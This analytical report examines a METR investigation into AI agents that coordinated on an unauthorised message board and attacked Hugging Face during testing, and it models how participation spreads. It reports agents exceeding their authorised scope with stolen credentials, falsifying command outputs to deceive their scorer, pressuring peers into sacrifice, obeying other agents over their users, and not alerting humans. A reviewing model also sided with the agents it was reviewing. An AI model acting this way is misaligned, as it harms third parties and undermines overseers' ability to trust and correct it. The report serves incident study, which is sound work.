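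### Testing whether the records were complete

An investigator can only count agents whose records are available. METR began with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain or of vulnerabilities used in the attack. This was a sensible way to find out what happened, but it can't give a participation rate, because the transcripts were chosen for showing signs of participation. A count based on them also couldn't have exceeded about 285.

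METR tested its set of agents by trying to trace messages on the board back to the agents that wrote them. It drew 100 messages at random, leaving out pieces of files. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face. METR could trace only three of those to an agent in its set, and OpenAI traced six with a more careful search.

Three out of fifteen is 20%, but with so few messages the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 45%. OpenAI repeated the test with 2,000 messages. About 300 were very clearly about attacking Hugging Face, and OpenAI traced 25% of those. Since the search missed some matches, OpenAI estimated that the records METR had studied over two visits contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

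METR had asked for broader data at the start of August, but OpenAI had preferred to go ahead with the existing set because assembling a complete one would take much longer. After confirming the shortfall, OpenAI invited the investigators back a third time and gave them the 1,196 transcripts from the text search. These partly overlapped with the earlier set, and the two sets together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

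METR then drew another 100 messages. It found the exact action that had posted the message for 93 of them, linked six more to an agent in the set without finding the action, and could not trace the last one. The rows of METR's table add up to 101, so it seems to have counted one message twice. Two of the six came from one agent whose machine had restarted and lost part of its record. That agent had noticed messages under its own name that it did not remember sending.

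So METR traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent. The simplest margin of error doesn't work this close to 100%, because it produces an upper limit above 100%. The Wilson interval avoids the problem:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the sample size, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.99 and n = 100, the interval runs from 94.6% to 99.8%. METR concludes that its agents wrote "well over 95%" of the messages. That is the most likely reading, but the sample alone does not rule out a figure just under 95%.

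The same formula applied to the 93 exact matches gives 86% to 97%, which fits METR's estimate that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The rest disappeared when machines restarted or transcripts stopped early. A separate calculation put the loss from restarts alone at 3–4%.

However, the test measures messages, and the count is of agents. Agents on the board wrote more than 50 messages each on average, so agents that post often dominate any random sample of messages. If the missing 1% of about 63,000 messages came from agents that wrote only five each, roughly 126 agents would be missing, or a tenth of the total. The test would also miss any agent that read the board and attacked Hugging Face but never posted.

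Some agents also communicated outside the main board. OpenAI estimated for METR that the board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that went through Artifactory, which METR thought plausible but did not look into closely. OpenAI and METR also found agents exchanging files through outside services, including Hugging Face. METR saw agents try and fail to delete messages from the board. However, OpenAI did not copy the board until July 20, after agents had gained much wider access to its systems, so agents may have deleted some messages before then.

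The group of 533 also depends on when each agent arrived, and METR had to estimate the times of most actions. METR checked its method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Errors were largest near the beginnings and ends of runs. A few agents may therefore be on the wrong side of the four-hour cutoff, but probably too few to lower a rate of over 90% by much.

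### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

GPT-5.6 Sol read the 1,300 transcripts in sections. No person read them all, and many ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). For each section, the model listed any entries that showed the behaviour in question, explained them and rated their importance. A program or model that sorts records in this way is called a classifier, and its mistakes directly affect the count.

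Two numbers describe those mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of true participants that the classifier finds. Specificity is the share of non-participants that it correctly leaves out. The rate an investigator observes mixes true participants that the classifier caught with others that it flagged by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

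true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

METR published neither sensitivity nor specificity, so any corrected figure is illustrative. The observed rate was 58.3% (700 of 1,200 agents). If sensitivity were 0.95 and specificity 0.90, the corrected rate would be 0.483 / 0.85, or 56.9%, which is about 682 agents.

The total barely changes because the classifier's errors nearly cancel. It would have missed about 34 of the 682 true participants and wrongly flagged about 52 of the 518 others. These errors would still matter to anyone studying individual agents, since about one in thirteen of the flagged agents would not have taken part.

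Other assumptions move the total further.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 62.7% | 753 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 61.0% | 732 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 56.9% | 682 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 51.1% | 613 |

METR's results put a lower limit on the classifier's sensitivity. The observed rate is a weighted average of the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, so it can't be higher than the sensitivity if the classifier is better than chance. METR observed a rate of over 90% among the 533 agents, so if it used the same classifier for that figure, sensitivity in this group must have been above 90%. Sensitivity may have been lower for agents with short or incomplete transcripts, which gave the classifier less evidence.

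Specificity is harder to estimate, and using the figure from another search is risky. METR also searched for agents that considered alerting a human. That search returned ten hits, three to six of them genuine, so it wrongly flagged at most seven of about 1,300 transcripts, which puts its specificity above 99%. Using 0.90 in the formula for that search would give an impossible rate of minus 11%, so 0.90 is too low there. But considering an alert is a rare and distinctive event. Deciding whether an agent's research was "clearly instrumental" to an attack takes more judgement, so a classifier is likely to produce more false positives.

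The count also depends on how the search instructions are worded. When METR searched for agents interested in tampering with their transcripts, a narrow reading of the criterion gave about 20%. Earlier searches with looser criteria, which also covered some other ways of tampering with the scorer, gave around 50%. Correcting for classifier error can't reconcile these figures, because the searches counted different things.

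An investigator can estimate both missing values by having people label a random sample of transcripts without seeing the classifier's answers. The sample should include many transcripts that the classifier rejected, because sensitivity can't be estimated without them. Labelling transcripts this long would be expensive, but even 100 would let the investigator measure these values instead of assuming them.

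### Altered transcripts and a model that took part

METR found small-scale falsification in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. In each, an agent had made the recorded result of a command differ from what really happened. The search missed at least one known case, so the true number is probably higher.

OpenAI, however, reports that it observed attempts to manipulate these records but that none affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. The two statements may refer to different logs, since a company can record the same run in several places, but neither organisation explains the difference. An operator who relies on such records should find out which copy agents can affect.

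Even if the classifier had put all 96 agents in the wrong group, the number of participants would still be between 604 and 796, or 50% to 66% of the board. An error that large is very unlikely, because the agents were trying to deceive a program that they thought would check how they had obtained their flags, and they had no evident reason to hide that they were working on Hugging Face. METR also found no sign that they had manipulated their written reasoning to fool the scorer, so an agent's plans would usually be visible even where a command's output was false.

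A more awkward problem is that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was used to read the transcripts, had also taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-sounding description. The model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When a second copy of the model was asked to review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

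Other errors were plainer. One analysis omitted a large amount of data from an early chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR did not notice the model misleading it on purpose, but could not rule this out.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. A person can check whether an agent uploaded a file to Hugging Face, which is largely a matter of fact. Sympathy for the agent is more likely to distort a judgment about whether it meant to deceive anyone, because that depends on interpretation. If sympathy affected the count at all, it probably lowered it, because the model would have treated some contributions as innocent. Running the same search on a sample with another developer's model would be an easy way to test for this.

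### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI asked for the investigation, set its dates and agreed its seven questions with the investigators. It could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report notes it. Some of the noted gaps are relevant to the count. Knowing the number of agents launched would turn the 7% bound into a rate, and knowing the exact budgets would help to show how strongly the board selected for long-running agents.

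The totals of 1,200 and 700 stop at July 13, so they leave out a later group of agents that rediscovered the board after that date and began using it. OpenAI's account covers the wider period, including the later break-ins to its internal systems, but gives no count of the agents involved. Forlini notes that OpenAI also did not publish the exact instructions it gave its agents. METR describes the instructions as clearly limiting agents to the named vulnerability, so there is little doubt that the attack was out of scope, but outsiders can't check the wording.

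Critics of the arrangement argued that three investigators were far too few and that the questions were too narrow, since they left out whether the attack was part of a wider pattern and how the behaviour had arisen in training. They also objected to the use of a model involved in the attack and to the lack of access to the internal research model, which OpenAI had made off limits even to its own researchers. Their most serious complaint was that a company that can edit a report, and decide whether to invite its authors next time, has influence over them even if it never uses it. Some wanted a system closer to air accident investigation, in which a public body has its own right of access.

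METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It says it depends on good working relationships with companies and did not want to discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents. It concedes that these considerations affected its judgement when drafting, editing and agreeing on redactions, but it stands by its substantive conclusions.

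Such pressure seems more likely to soften a description than to change a number. It also counts in OpenAI's favour that the company confirmed its first set of data was badly incomplete and then supplied records that revealed a much larger group of participants. But METR could not search OpenAI's systems itself. OpenAI said the transcripts were unredacted, and although METR saw nothing to contradict this, it had no separate source for checking the number of agents. Hugging Face's logs could confirm what the agents did to its servers, but an independent count would require direct access to OpenAI's record of every run it launched.

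## Finding out why agents joined and why a few refused

Each agent's chain of thought gives some evidence of why it joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR used this reasoning to classify the motives of 100 agents and looked for agents that hesitated, refused or considered telling a human.

### What agents wrote when they joined

The 100 agents were those that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of July 11. GPT-5.6 Sol read their transcripts and labelled every reason it found.

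| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its code, or direct access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment from another agent, or a share of divided work | 25 |
| Getting the test target reset | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

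The counts add up to 367, so the average agent received between three and four labels. At least 86 agents must have wanted both information about the scorer and solutions or records. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully.

GPT-5.6 Sol also assigned each agent a main motive. For about 60%, it was to understand the scorer or get its code, and for about 30%, it was to get solutions or other agents' records. METR thinks many in the smaller group may have wanted the records for something other than a solution. The split therefore favours METR's view that the agents were after the scorer, but it doesn't rule out OpenAI's view that they wanted solutions.

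These figures have no comparison group. Agents on the message board had been studying the scorer for two days, so an agent that stayed out of the attack might well have received the same labels. The figures describe what joiners wanted but can't show that this made them join. Agents that joined at another time may also have had other reasons, especially those involved before anyone had got data out of a Hugging Face server.

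Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them. JAN183411, which later became one of the main coordinators, noted that another agent had already searched one collection of records for its task and found nothing. It decided to look further because other records might contain new ideas, it had a large budget, and it could "help broader ecosystem". Other agents thought Hugging Face might host part of the scorer or the test targets. METR could not find out why some of them believed this about the targets.

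### Agents knew the attack was out of scope

The agents don't seem to have mistaken the attack for part of the test. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task.

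This finding comes from only 10 to 30 transcripts, drawn at random by METR from a set that OpenAI selected for signs of the intrusion. It is good evidence that many participants knew they were exceeding their scope, but it does not give a rate for all 700.

The agent that decided to continue cited its impossible task and its peers. The impossible task explains why it wanted another way to pass, but not why it thought attacking a third party was acceptable. Its remark about peers seems to explain that. The remark also suggests that an agent's decision may depend on how many others have already joined, which is the starting point for formal models of how participation spreads.

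### Agents that gave up their own chances

Some of the group's experiments could make an agent lose its task. For example, an agent could test whether taking down a test target would cause one of the group's easier replacements to load, but it could not get its original target back if the experiment failed.

Other experiments could disable the agent itself. On the evening of July 9, an agent warned the others to stop one test of falsified command results because the volunteers had all gone silent. METR found that seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning. In the surrounding 16 hours, no more than four agents stopped in any other five-minute period. METR did not confirm that the test was the cause.

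Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left. They also appealed to the belief that "poisoned" agents, those that had already seen their predicted flag, could no longer pass. An agent called KAM1196A had promised to run a risky experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent, ARVO36861B, urged it to keep its promise, arguing that KAM1196A was poisoned and had no score to lose, while the result would save hundreds of others. KAM1196A wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away the rest of its budget, but that fairness and the total benefit were reasons to go ahead. It decided to honour the promise, although METR could not confirm that it carried out the experiment.

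EARLY[big] was also poisoned, but it still had a very large budget. It worried that it would lose its own chance if it ended its run for the group. Other agents told it to go ahead, and it eventually agreed: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." METR discovered this case late and did not learn how the experiment turned out.

These agents were wrong to think they had nothing to lose, since they could have passed by submitting the predicted flag. The recruiter even appears to have asked KAM1196A, in its message, to give up that passing answer and submit a deliberately wrong flag.

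Agents that thought they could still succeed were less willing to risk their chances. Agent 49903, which had invented the trip-wire for observing the scorer, planned an ambitious version for its own submission. But it was already more than 90% confident in the predicted flag, and it estimated that the experiment would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might carry more than a 20% risk of failing its task, so it deleted the trip-wire minutes before submitting.

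Agents also protected one another's chances of passing. When an agent that was not poisoned asked whether it could use a new falsification technique to pass, the technique's developer warned it not to try this with its real flag yet. A failed attempt could have poisoned the agent, and its chance of passing mattered more than trying out the technique. So the group tended to direct the risk towards agents that seemed to have the least to lose.

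### The few that held back

METR reports that one agent declined to take part at all. This agent noticed a Hugging Face account that had uploaded malicious datasets, worked out that another agent probably controlled the account, and concluded that this was malicious activity it should stay away from.

Only one refusal turned up, but none of METR's twelve searches of the full set of transcripts looked for refusals, so there may have been others. Up to 53 of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack did not join, and METR does not say why. Some may have refused, while others may have been busy or run out of budget.

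Another agent obtained a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's running machines, and decided against doing either because of the ethical risk. But it kept investigating and using stolen credentials.

In a third case, an agent found email credentials on the rented machine the group had broken into. It considered sending a polite request to the owner of a private dataset, but thought this might count as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), so it asked the board for consent or a veto. 38148c vetoed the email and advised getting data only through Hugging Face, and the first agent obeyed.

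38148c's restraint was surprising, since it had found the stolen Hugging Face credentials and later opened the way into the company's servers. It apparently treated deceiving a person as worse than breaking into a computer. Many other agents behaved as if they made a similar distinction, often reasoning about evading automated security checks but seldom about deceiving people. There were exceptions, though. One agent chose a stolen account for a data request because it looked established, which made the owner more likely to approve.

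METR found a few more agents that made small changes to their plans for ethical reasons, but such concerns rarely affected what agents did. The email case is encouraging because a single objection was enough to stop the action. But this depended on one agent asking first and another objecting, and neither can be relied on in a group where most members are already taking part in an attack.

### Why no agent told a human

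In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered telling a human about the cheating or the attack, and none of them tried.

One agent considered reporting exposed credentials but decided that this was not its task. Another recognised a serious security breach at Hugging Face and wrote, "We can notify? No user." It was running without a person in the conversation. A third concluded that it should stop using some third-party data, but thought it had no way to report this externally.

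The lack of an obvious way to report the activity probably mattered, and giving agents one is a natural remedy to test. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the agents had found ways onto the internet, asked dataset owners for access, and discussed sending an email. According to METR, the agents that thought they couldn't report the activity did not look for a way to do it. Most of the others never mentioned reporting, even when they wrote that the activity was wrong.

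Some agents reported problems to the message board instead. After seeing a private key in some logs, one agent asked the board for urgent containment. The request was a sensible reaction to a leaked key, but it went to the group that had probably caused the leak.

### The score and the group

Four explanations fit at least part of this record. Agents may have been pursuing their task score, acting out of concern for their peers, following habits of cooperation learned in training, or treating other agents' messages as instructions.

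Pursuit of the score explains a great deal with few assumptions, including the near-universal interest in the scorer and the number of agents on the board whose tasks no model had solved. It also fits what the agents tried to hide. They worked hard to mislead the automated scorer, but both METR and OpenAI found little sign that they were trying to hide from human reviewers. If their main aim had been to avoid human intervention, they would probably have tried harder to hide from people, who could have shut down the whole operation.

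The Effective Altruism Forum post *how on earth did openai train a model that is more loyal* extends this explanation. In its interpretation, the agents seemed certain that their grader would judge them only on whether they reached the goal, and this led them to hack third parties, cover up evidence and pressure one another into self-sacrifice.

Self-interest could explain the pressure, because a recruiter could benefit from another agent's experiment. It is harder to explain why the recruits agreed. An agent that thinks it can't pass has nothing to lose or gain from an experiment, so if it cared only about its own score, it would be indifferent. Something else must have led the recruits to agree. Trip-wires are also hard to explain this way, because the agent that set one had stopped by the time the trip-wire worked. One agent recognised that the information would be "not useful to us, but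 shared pool", and set the trip-wire anyway.

Concern for peers would explain why agents joined. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, writes that agents were often interested in helping their peers or improving the group's capabilities even when their own task gained nothing. She found the incident far more severe than she had expected, partly because of these motives. Clark (2026), who quotes her in *Import AI 471*, calls the behaviour "a kind of selflessness" that makes the agents frightening opponents. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI.

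A good deal of evidence supports Cotra's interpretation. Agents usually shared discoveries without asking for anything in return. Explicit trades were rare, though two agents once agreed to watch over each other's replacement programs in case either of them stopped. METR also saw no sign of free-riding. Agents could have worked only on their own tasks and left the shared projects to others, but most took on some of the shared work. Several passed on their notes when their runs were about to end.

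However, GPT-5.6 Sol found an explicit wish to help peers in only 21 of the 100 joiners. METR's summary lists this wish among the general reasons agents joined, but 21 cases are too few to support that. Some agents may have wanted to help without writing it down. Even so, concern for peers explains how agents behaved within the group better than it explains why they joined the attack.

The agents' concern was also narrow. They cared about other agents trying to pass the same test, but much less about the people whose systems they were breaking into. KAM1196A justified its decision by the total benefit, and the warning to the agent that was not poisoned also makes sense as an attempt to get as many agents as possible through the test. Perhaps the agents were pursuing a score without caring much whose it was. That would explain both the cheating and the sacrifices, but we can't confirm it from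 the transcripts, because almost everything the agents could do for one another involved passing the test. A better experiment would let an agent help a peer with something that isn't scored.

### What training may have taught them

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long runs, and messages that led other agents away from their assigned goals. It traces some of this behaviour to training, which had rewarded its models for going out of bounds.

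In one training task, an agent had to publish a post that showed a particular update time on a local copy of a social media site. The interface had no way to set this time. The agent searched its environment, gained full control of the machine, changed the time, and earned a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the internal research model. In one such run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat, but more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

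OpenAI attributes the communication to training with the official collaboration tool. Training may also have had a more direct influence, because the internal research model was being trained while agents could use an earlier message board and reach the internet through Artifactory. Its agents may have learned that looking for such a channel could help them, which would make the July message board less spontaneous than it first appears.

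The difference between the two models is consistent with this. The internal research model's agents on the board seem to have joined about twice as often as GPT-5.6 Sol's. But that comparison is rough, and OpenAI doesn't report one with a similar model trained without the collaboration tool, so we can't use its evidence to separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes during training.

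Agents that joined for the score or out of concern for peers may also have been showing learned cooperation, since training could have produced either motive. It could also have produced a habit of joining group work with no particular aim. Some agents did join almost automatically. When one discovered a large group of agents, it suggested taking a place in one of the existing projects, with little thought about whether this would help its own task.

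OpenAI's description of the incident as an outlier is less convincing. The scale was new, but the conditions were fairly ordinary. The company wants its models to be persistent and concedes that it can't ensure every training problem is solvable in the intended way. On May 26, in unrelated work, its agents had already found exposed Hugging Face credentials and used them to create a repository on the site. Operators should not assume that the combination of long-running agents, faulty tasks and a shared service is rare.

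### Messages taken as instructions

Agents on the board sent one another thousands of requests, and METR notes that they may have taken some of these as instructions. A model trained to follow instructions might comply with such a request without adopting the sender's goals.

Some of the agents' reasoning fits this well. When KAM1196A first agreed to its experiment, it wrote, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Another agent found credentials for a cloud service and, because nobody had posted a HOLD against using them, concluded that it was free to find out what they could access. Both agents were treating the board as their principal.

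But direct orders can't explain why most of the agents joined. At most 25 of the 100 agents mentioned an assignment when they joined, and that count includes agents that simply took a share of the work. Agents also disobeyed one another. Some ignored HOLD messages, and KAM1196A tried to put off its experiment after agreeing to it. The agent that wrote about what "the user" had authorised clearly knew the difference between its principal and the board.

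Messages probably influenced which job an agent did, and when, more than whether it joined. Agents also used them to judge what was acceptable. The agent that wanted to send an email asked the board for permission, even though it knew the board was not its principal, and accepted the veto.

A principal's instructions may matter more than any of this. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests could fall more than a hundredfold when the agents ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. If the result holds up, the motives in the transcripts are more like tendencies than fixed drives, and they take over when the principal has said little about where the limits are.

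### How far written reasoning can settle the matter

Chain of thought is most useful for establishing what an agent knew. If an agent writes that the user has not authorised an attack, it almost certainly knew that. Motives are harder, because a model can write down a reason that had little effect on its action or omit one that had a large effect. When EARLY[big] called its sacrifice rational, that may have been the reason for its decision or a justification for giving in to pressure.

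Some evidence suggests that the agents were candid in their reasoning. They plainly described plans to fake evidence, and METR found none that altered its reasoning to fool the scorer. One agent speculated that its thoughts might not be logged. METR suggests that agents may have learned not to worry about a scorer reading their reasoning, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. It therefore seems unlikely that the agents were deliberately deceptive in their reasoning, but they could still have left things out.

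Readers outside OpenAI also see only a small selection of the agents' reasoning. The company allowed METR to publish thirty excerpts word for word, and METR paraphrased others, sometimes without being sure what they meant. GPT-5.6 Sol picked out most of the passages the investigators read, and its sympathy for the agents it reviewed could make self-sacrifice look more common or more noble than it was. In one search, METR looked specifically for agents that helped others without a clear benefit to themselves. It found many examples but gives no total that would show how typical they were.

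Experiments could separate the explanations better than more reading would. An investigator could restart an agent just before it joined and change one thing, such as telling it that it could still pass, removing its peers' messages, or presenting the same requests as text from an unknown source. If the agent still joined without the messages, neither peer pressure nor obedience to other agents would be necessary to explain its joining. METR had no opportunity to run such experiments on the internal research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol is still available, but it accounted for only about 5% of the attack.

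## Modelling how participation spreads through a group

At least one participant in the attack on Hugging Face gave its peers' behaviour as a reason to continue. If agents influence one another in this way, nobody can predict what a group will do by adding up what each agent would do alone. Sociologists and economists have studied the same problem in riots, strikes and bank runs. Their models show how two almost identical groups can behave very differently, and why it is hard to tell afterwards whether the members copied one another.

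### Thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) considers people who choose whether to join something when the benefits and drawbacks of each choice depend on how many others join. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must join before that person does.

Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people in a square. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone else. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins, followed by the person with a threshold of 2, until all 100 are rioting. Replacing the person whose threshold is 1 with somebody whose threshold is 2 raises the average threshold by only 0.01. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends with one participant.

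Granovetter concludes that inferring people's dispositions from what a group did is risky. Newspapers would describe his first crowd as radicals and his second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker. Someone judging an AI incident can make the same mistake. Over 90% of the agents already on the message board joined the attack, but this doesn't mean that 90% would have attacked anyone on their own. A test in which one agent misbehaves and the rest carry on working doesn't show that the rest were unwilling to join in.

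The general rule is short:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

Here r(t) is the share of the group that has joined by step t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. If 60% have joined, everyone with a threshold of 60% or less will have joined by the next step. The process stops when F(r) = r. Some groups have several such stopping points, a result that *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* attributes to the economist Thomas Schelling. Which one a group reaches depends on the share that had joined at the start.

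Chance also affects how far participation spreads. Suppose crowds of 100 form at random from a large population in which every threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common. Granovetter calculates that 37% of these crowds will contain nobody with a threshold of 0, and another 14% will contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1. So about half the crowds will produce at most one rioter. A laboratory that runs a group test only once may therefore see no trouble just by luck.

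Some participants may also influence a person more than others do. In another of Granovetter's examples, 48 of 100 people have joined, and a bystander has a threshold of 50%. The bystander has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined. If friends count double, the bystander perceives 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. Agents on the message board formed teams with others that had the same task, and a few teammates may similarly have influenced an agent more than other participants did.

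### When the members are copies

The people in Granovetter's crowd all have different thresholds, while copies of one model working on similar tasks probably have similar ones. Suppose 100 agents all have a threshold of 25. Without outside influence, none of them joins. If 24 join for some outside reason, the total stays at 24, but if 25 do, the other 75 join at the next step.

A little variation in the agents' thresholds makes it easier for participation to spread through the group. The table below assumes that thresholds follow a bell curve centred on 25. "Starters" are agents that join regardless of what the others do.

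| Spread of thresholds (standard deviation) | Starters needed to bring in nearly all 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25 |
| 5 | 14 |
| 10 | 4 |
| Just above 12.2 | 0 |

The last row is Granovetter's own result. With no starters, at most about six people join when the spread is below about 12.2, but nearly 100 join when it is just above that value. The other rows extend his rule to a group in which a share s are starters, so the process stops when r = s + (1 − s)F(r). With a spread of 5, for example, 13 starters bring the total to only about 15, while 14 bring in nearly everybody.

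Participation is hard to start in a group of similar agents, but once enough agents have joined, almost all the others do too. An operator might see almost no participation in many runs and then almost complete participation in the next, with few runs at intermediate levels.

The size of the group may also matter if agents respond to the number of others taking part rather than the share. An agent reading a message board sees the agents that post but not those that stay away, so it seems more likely to respond to the number. Suppose one agent in a hundred joins unprompted and the rest join once they see 25 others taking part. A group of 5,000 will have about 50 starters, which is enough to draw in everyone who reads the board. A group of 100 will have about one, which is too few to draw in anyone else, so a small trial would not reveal how participation spreads in the larger group.

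Even copies of one model don't behave identically, because a model usually generates each word partly at random. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited Granovetter's model and found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make a group's outcome more predictable, because it depends less on exactly who is in the group. In Granovetter's second crowd, one person joining by chance would restart the chain, and all 100 would riot. The July agents also differed in their budgets and in how much they thought they had to lose, which would have made their thresholds vary more.

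### Tipping points in groups of language models

Groups of language models have reached tipping points in laboratory experiments, at least over harmless choices. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) mostly studied groups of 24 copies of one model. At each step, two randomly paired agents each chose a letter from a list. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points; otherwise both lost 50. Each agent could see its last five rounds, but its instructions did not mention a larger group.

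Groups of all four models tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama) settled on a single letter. Three of the four models did so within 15 rounds, and groups as large as 200 agents also reached agreement.

The groups had preferences that their members did not show at first. When the only options were Q and M, new agents chose between them about equally, yet groups tended to settle on M, so testing new agents one at a time would have missed the preference. It came from how agents reacted to experience. A Llama 3.1 agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time.

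Next, the researchers took groups that had agreed on one letter and introduced agents that always chose the other. The share of committed agents needed to convert the whole group ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The 2% was for Llama 3 in a group of 48, where a single committed agent was enough. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents. A similar experiment with people had found a tipping point of about 25%. Because the range is so wide, an operator can't assume that a tipping point measured for one model or one choice will hold for another.

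Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM Behaviors are Observationally Equivalent to Data Leakage*, object that the models' training data included such games and that the models were reproducing what they had learned from it. When Barrie and Törnberg gave a model the instructions, its output identified a coordination game and described repeating a successful move as the best strategy.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that knowing the game does not tell an agent which letter will win. They also asked several models whether an agent in the game was facing one player or a whole population, and every response was one player. An agent that rigidly followed the two-player advice would keep its first successful letter, which would prevent agreement across the group. And if the agents were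 only preserving a known solution, committed minorities should not have been able to overturn it.

The reply is persuasive about the group results, because the agents clearly adjusted to what they encountered. It doesn't rule out that training taught them to adjust this way, which would matter if they faced a less familiar situation.

Neither side has much evidence about misconduct. The letters were harmless and interchangeable, and no instruction prohibited either. Agents also earned points for matching, so they had good reason to adopt a letter that their partners kept using. The July agents earned no points for joining an attack. An agent that switches from Q to M to match its partners might still refuse to break into a company's servers when its partners do.

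### Information cascades

In Granovetter's model, other people's participation changes what a person stands to gain or lose by joining. Other people's participation can also change what a person believes. In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how this can lead sensible people to ignore their own evidence. The second group called the result an informational cascade.

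Suppose agents decide one at a time whether a project is worth joining. Each has a private clue that is right two times out of three. It can see what earlier agents chose but not their clues, and it follows its own clue when the evidence is evenly balanced. If the first two agents join, the third can infer that both had encouraging clues. Even if its own clue is discouraging, the evidence is two to one in favour, so it joins. Its choice therefore gives the fourth agent no new information, so the fourth and every later agent are in the same position and join whatever their own clues.

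The group settles on the wrong choice one time in five, however many agents there are. This is because the first two clues are both wrong one time in nine and both right four times in nine, and in the remaining cases they cancel out and the process starts again. Pooling a few hundred clues instead would almost always give the right answer. Because such a cascade rests on two clues, one good piece of public evidence can reverse it.

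Agents on the message board could post their evidence as well as their choices, which should have made cascades less common. When one agent predicted the next machine restart from very little data, others quickly pointed out the error. The belief that the scorer would read transcripts looks more like a cascade, because agents passed it on as fact and those that could have disproved it had already stopped. But many agents could also have reached it on their own from the task instructions.

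Copying in this sense differs from responding to the same news. If an agent posts proof that it has taken data from a server, a hundred readers may join because of the proof, and each would have joined even as the only reader. In a cascade, agents join because others have joined, so hiding the earlier agents' choices would change what later agents do.

### What an agent gives up by joining

Thresholds and cascades leave out the costs that some July agents weighed explicitly, such as losing the chance to pass their own task. A simple condition includes them. An agent joins if

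w × N × d > q

where w is the weight it gives to each peer's success compared with its own, N is the number of peers, d is how much its contribution raises each peer's chance of passing, and q is the chance of passing that it gives up.

For example, if w = 0.1, N = 500 and d = 0.001, the left side is 0.05. An agent that gives up a 2% chance of passing (q = 0.02) joins, while one that gives up a 30% chance (q = 0.30) does not. Nobody has measured these values for real agents, but the condition fits the fact that recruiters approached agents that seemed to have little chance of passing left.

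It also shows why agents in a large group can make sacrifices for one another even when they care only slightly about each other. With the same w and d, the agent with q = 0.02 joins when it has more than 200 peers, and the agent with q = 0.30 when it has more than 3,000. This assumes that d stays the same as the group grows, which is reasonable for information about a scorer, since any number of agents can use it, but not for something only one agent can have. The condition also leaves out any reluctance to harm outsiders, which would add to the right side, as would a penalty.

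An agent that cares only about itself has w = 0. It gains only its own share of the benefit, 0.001 in the example, which is less than either cost. The economist Mancur Olson used this reasoning in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) to argue that members of a large group will usually leave shared work to others, because each member receives the benefit anyway and one contribution makes little difference. Olson expected people to contribute only if somebody forced them to or gave contributors a separate reward.

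METR noticed no such free-riding on the message board, although agents preferred work that would help with their own tasks and a small fraction did only that kind of work. One agent considered whether another's success would improve its own score, then decided to help anyway because helping would be altruistic and it had a large budget.

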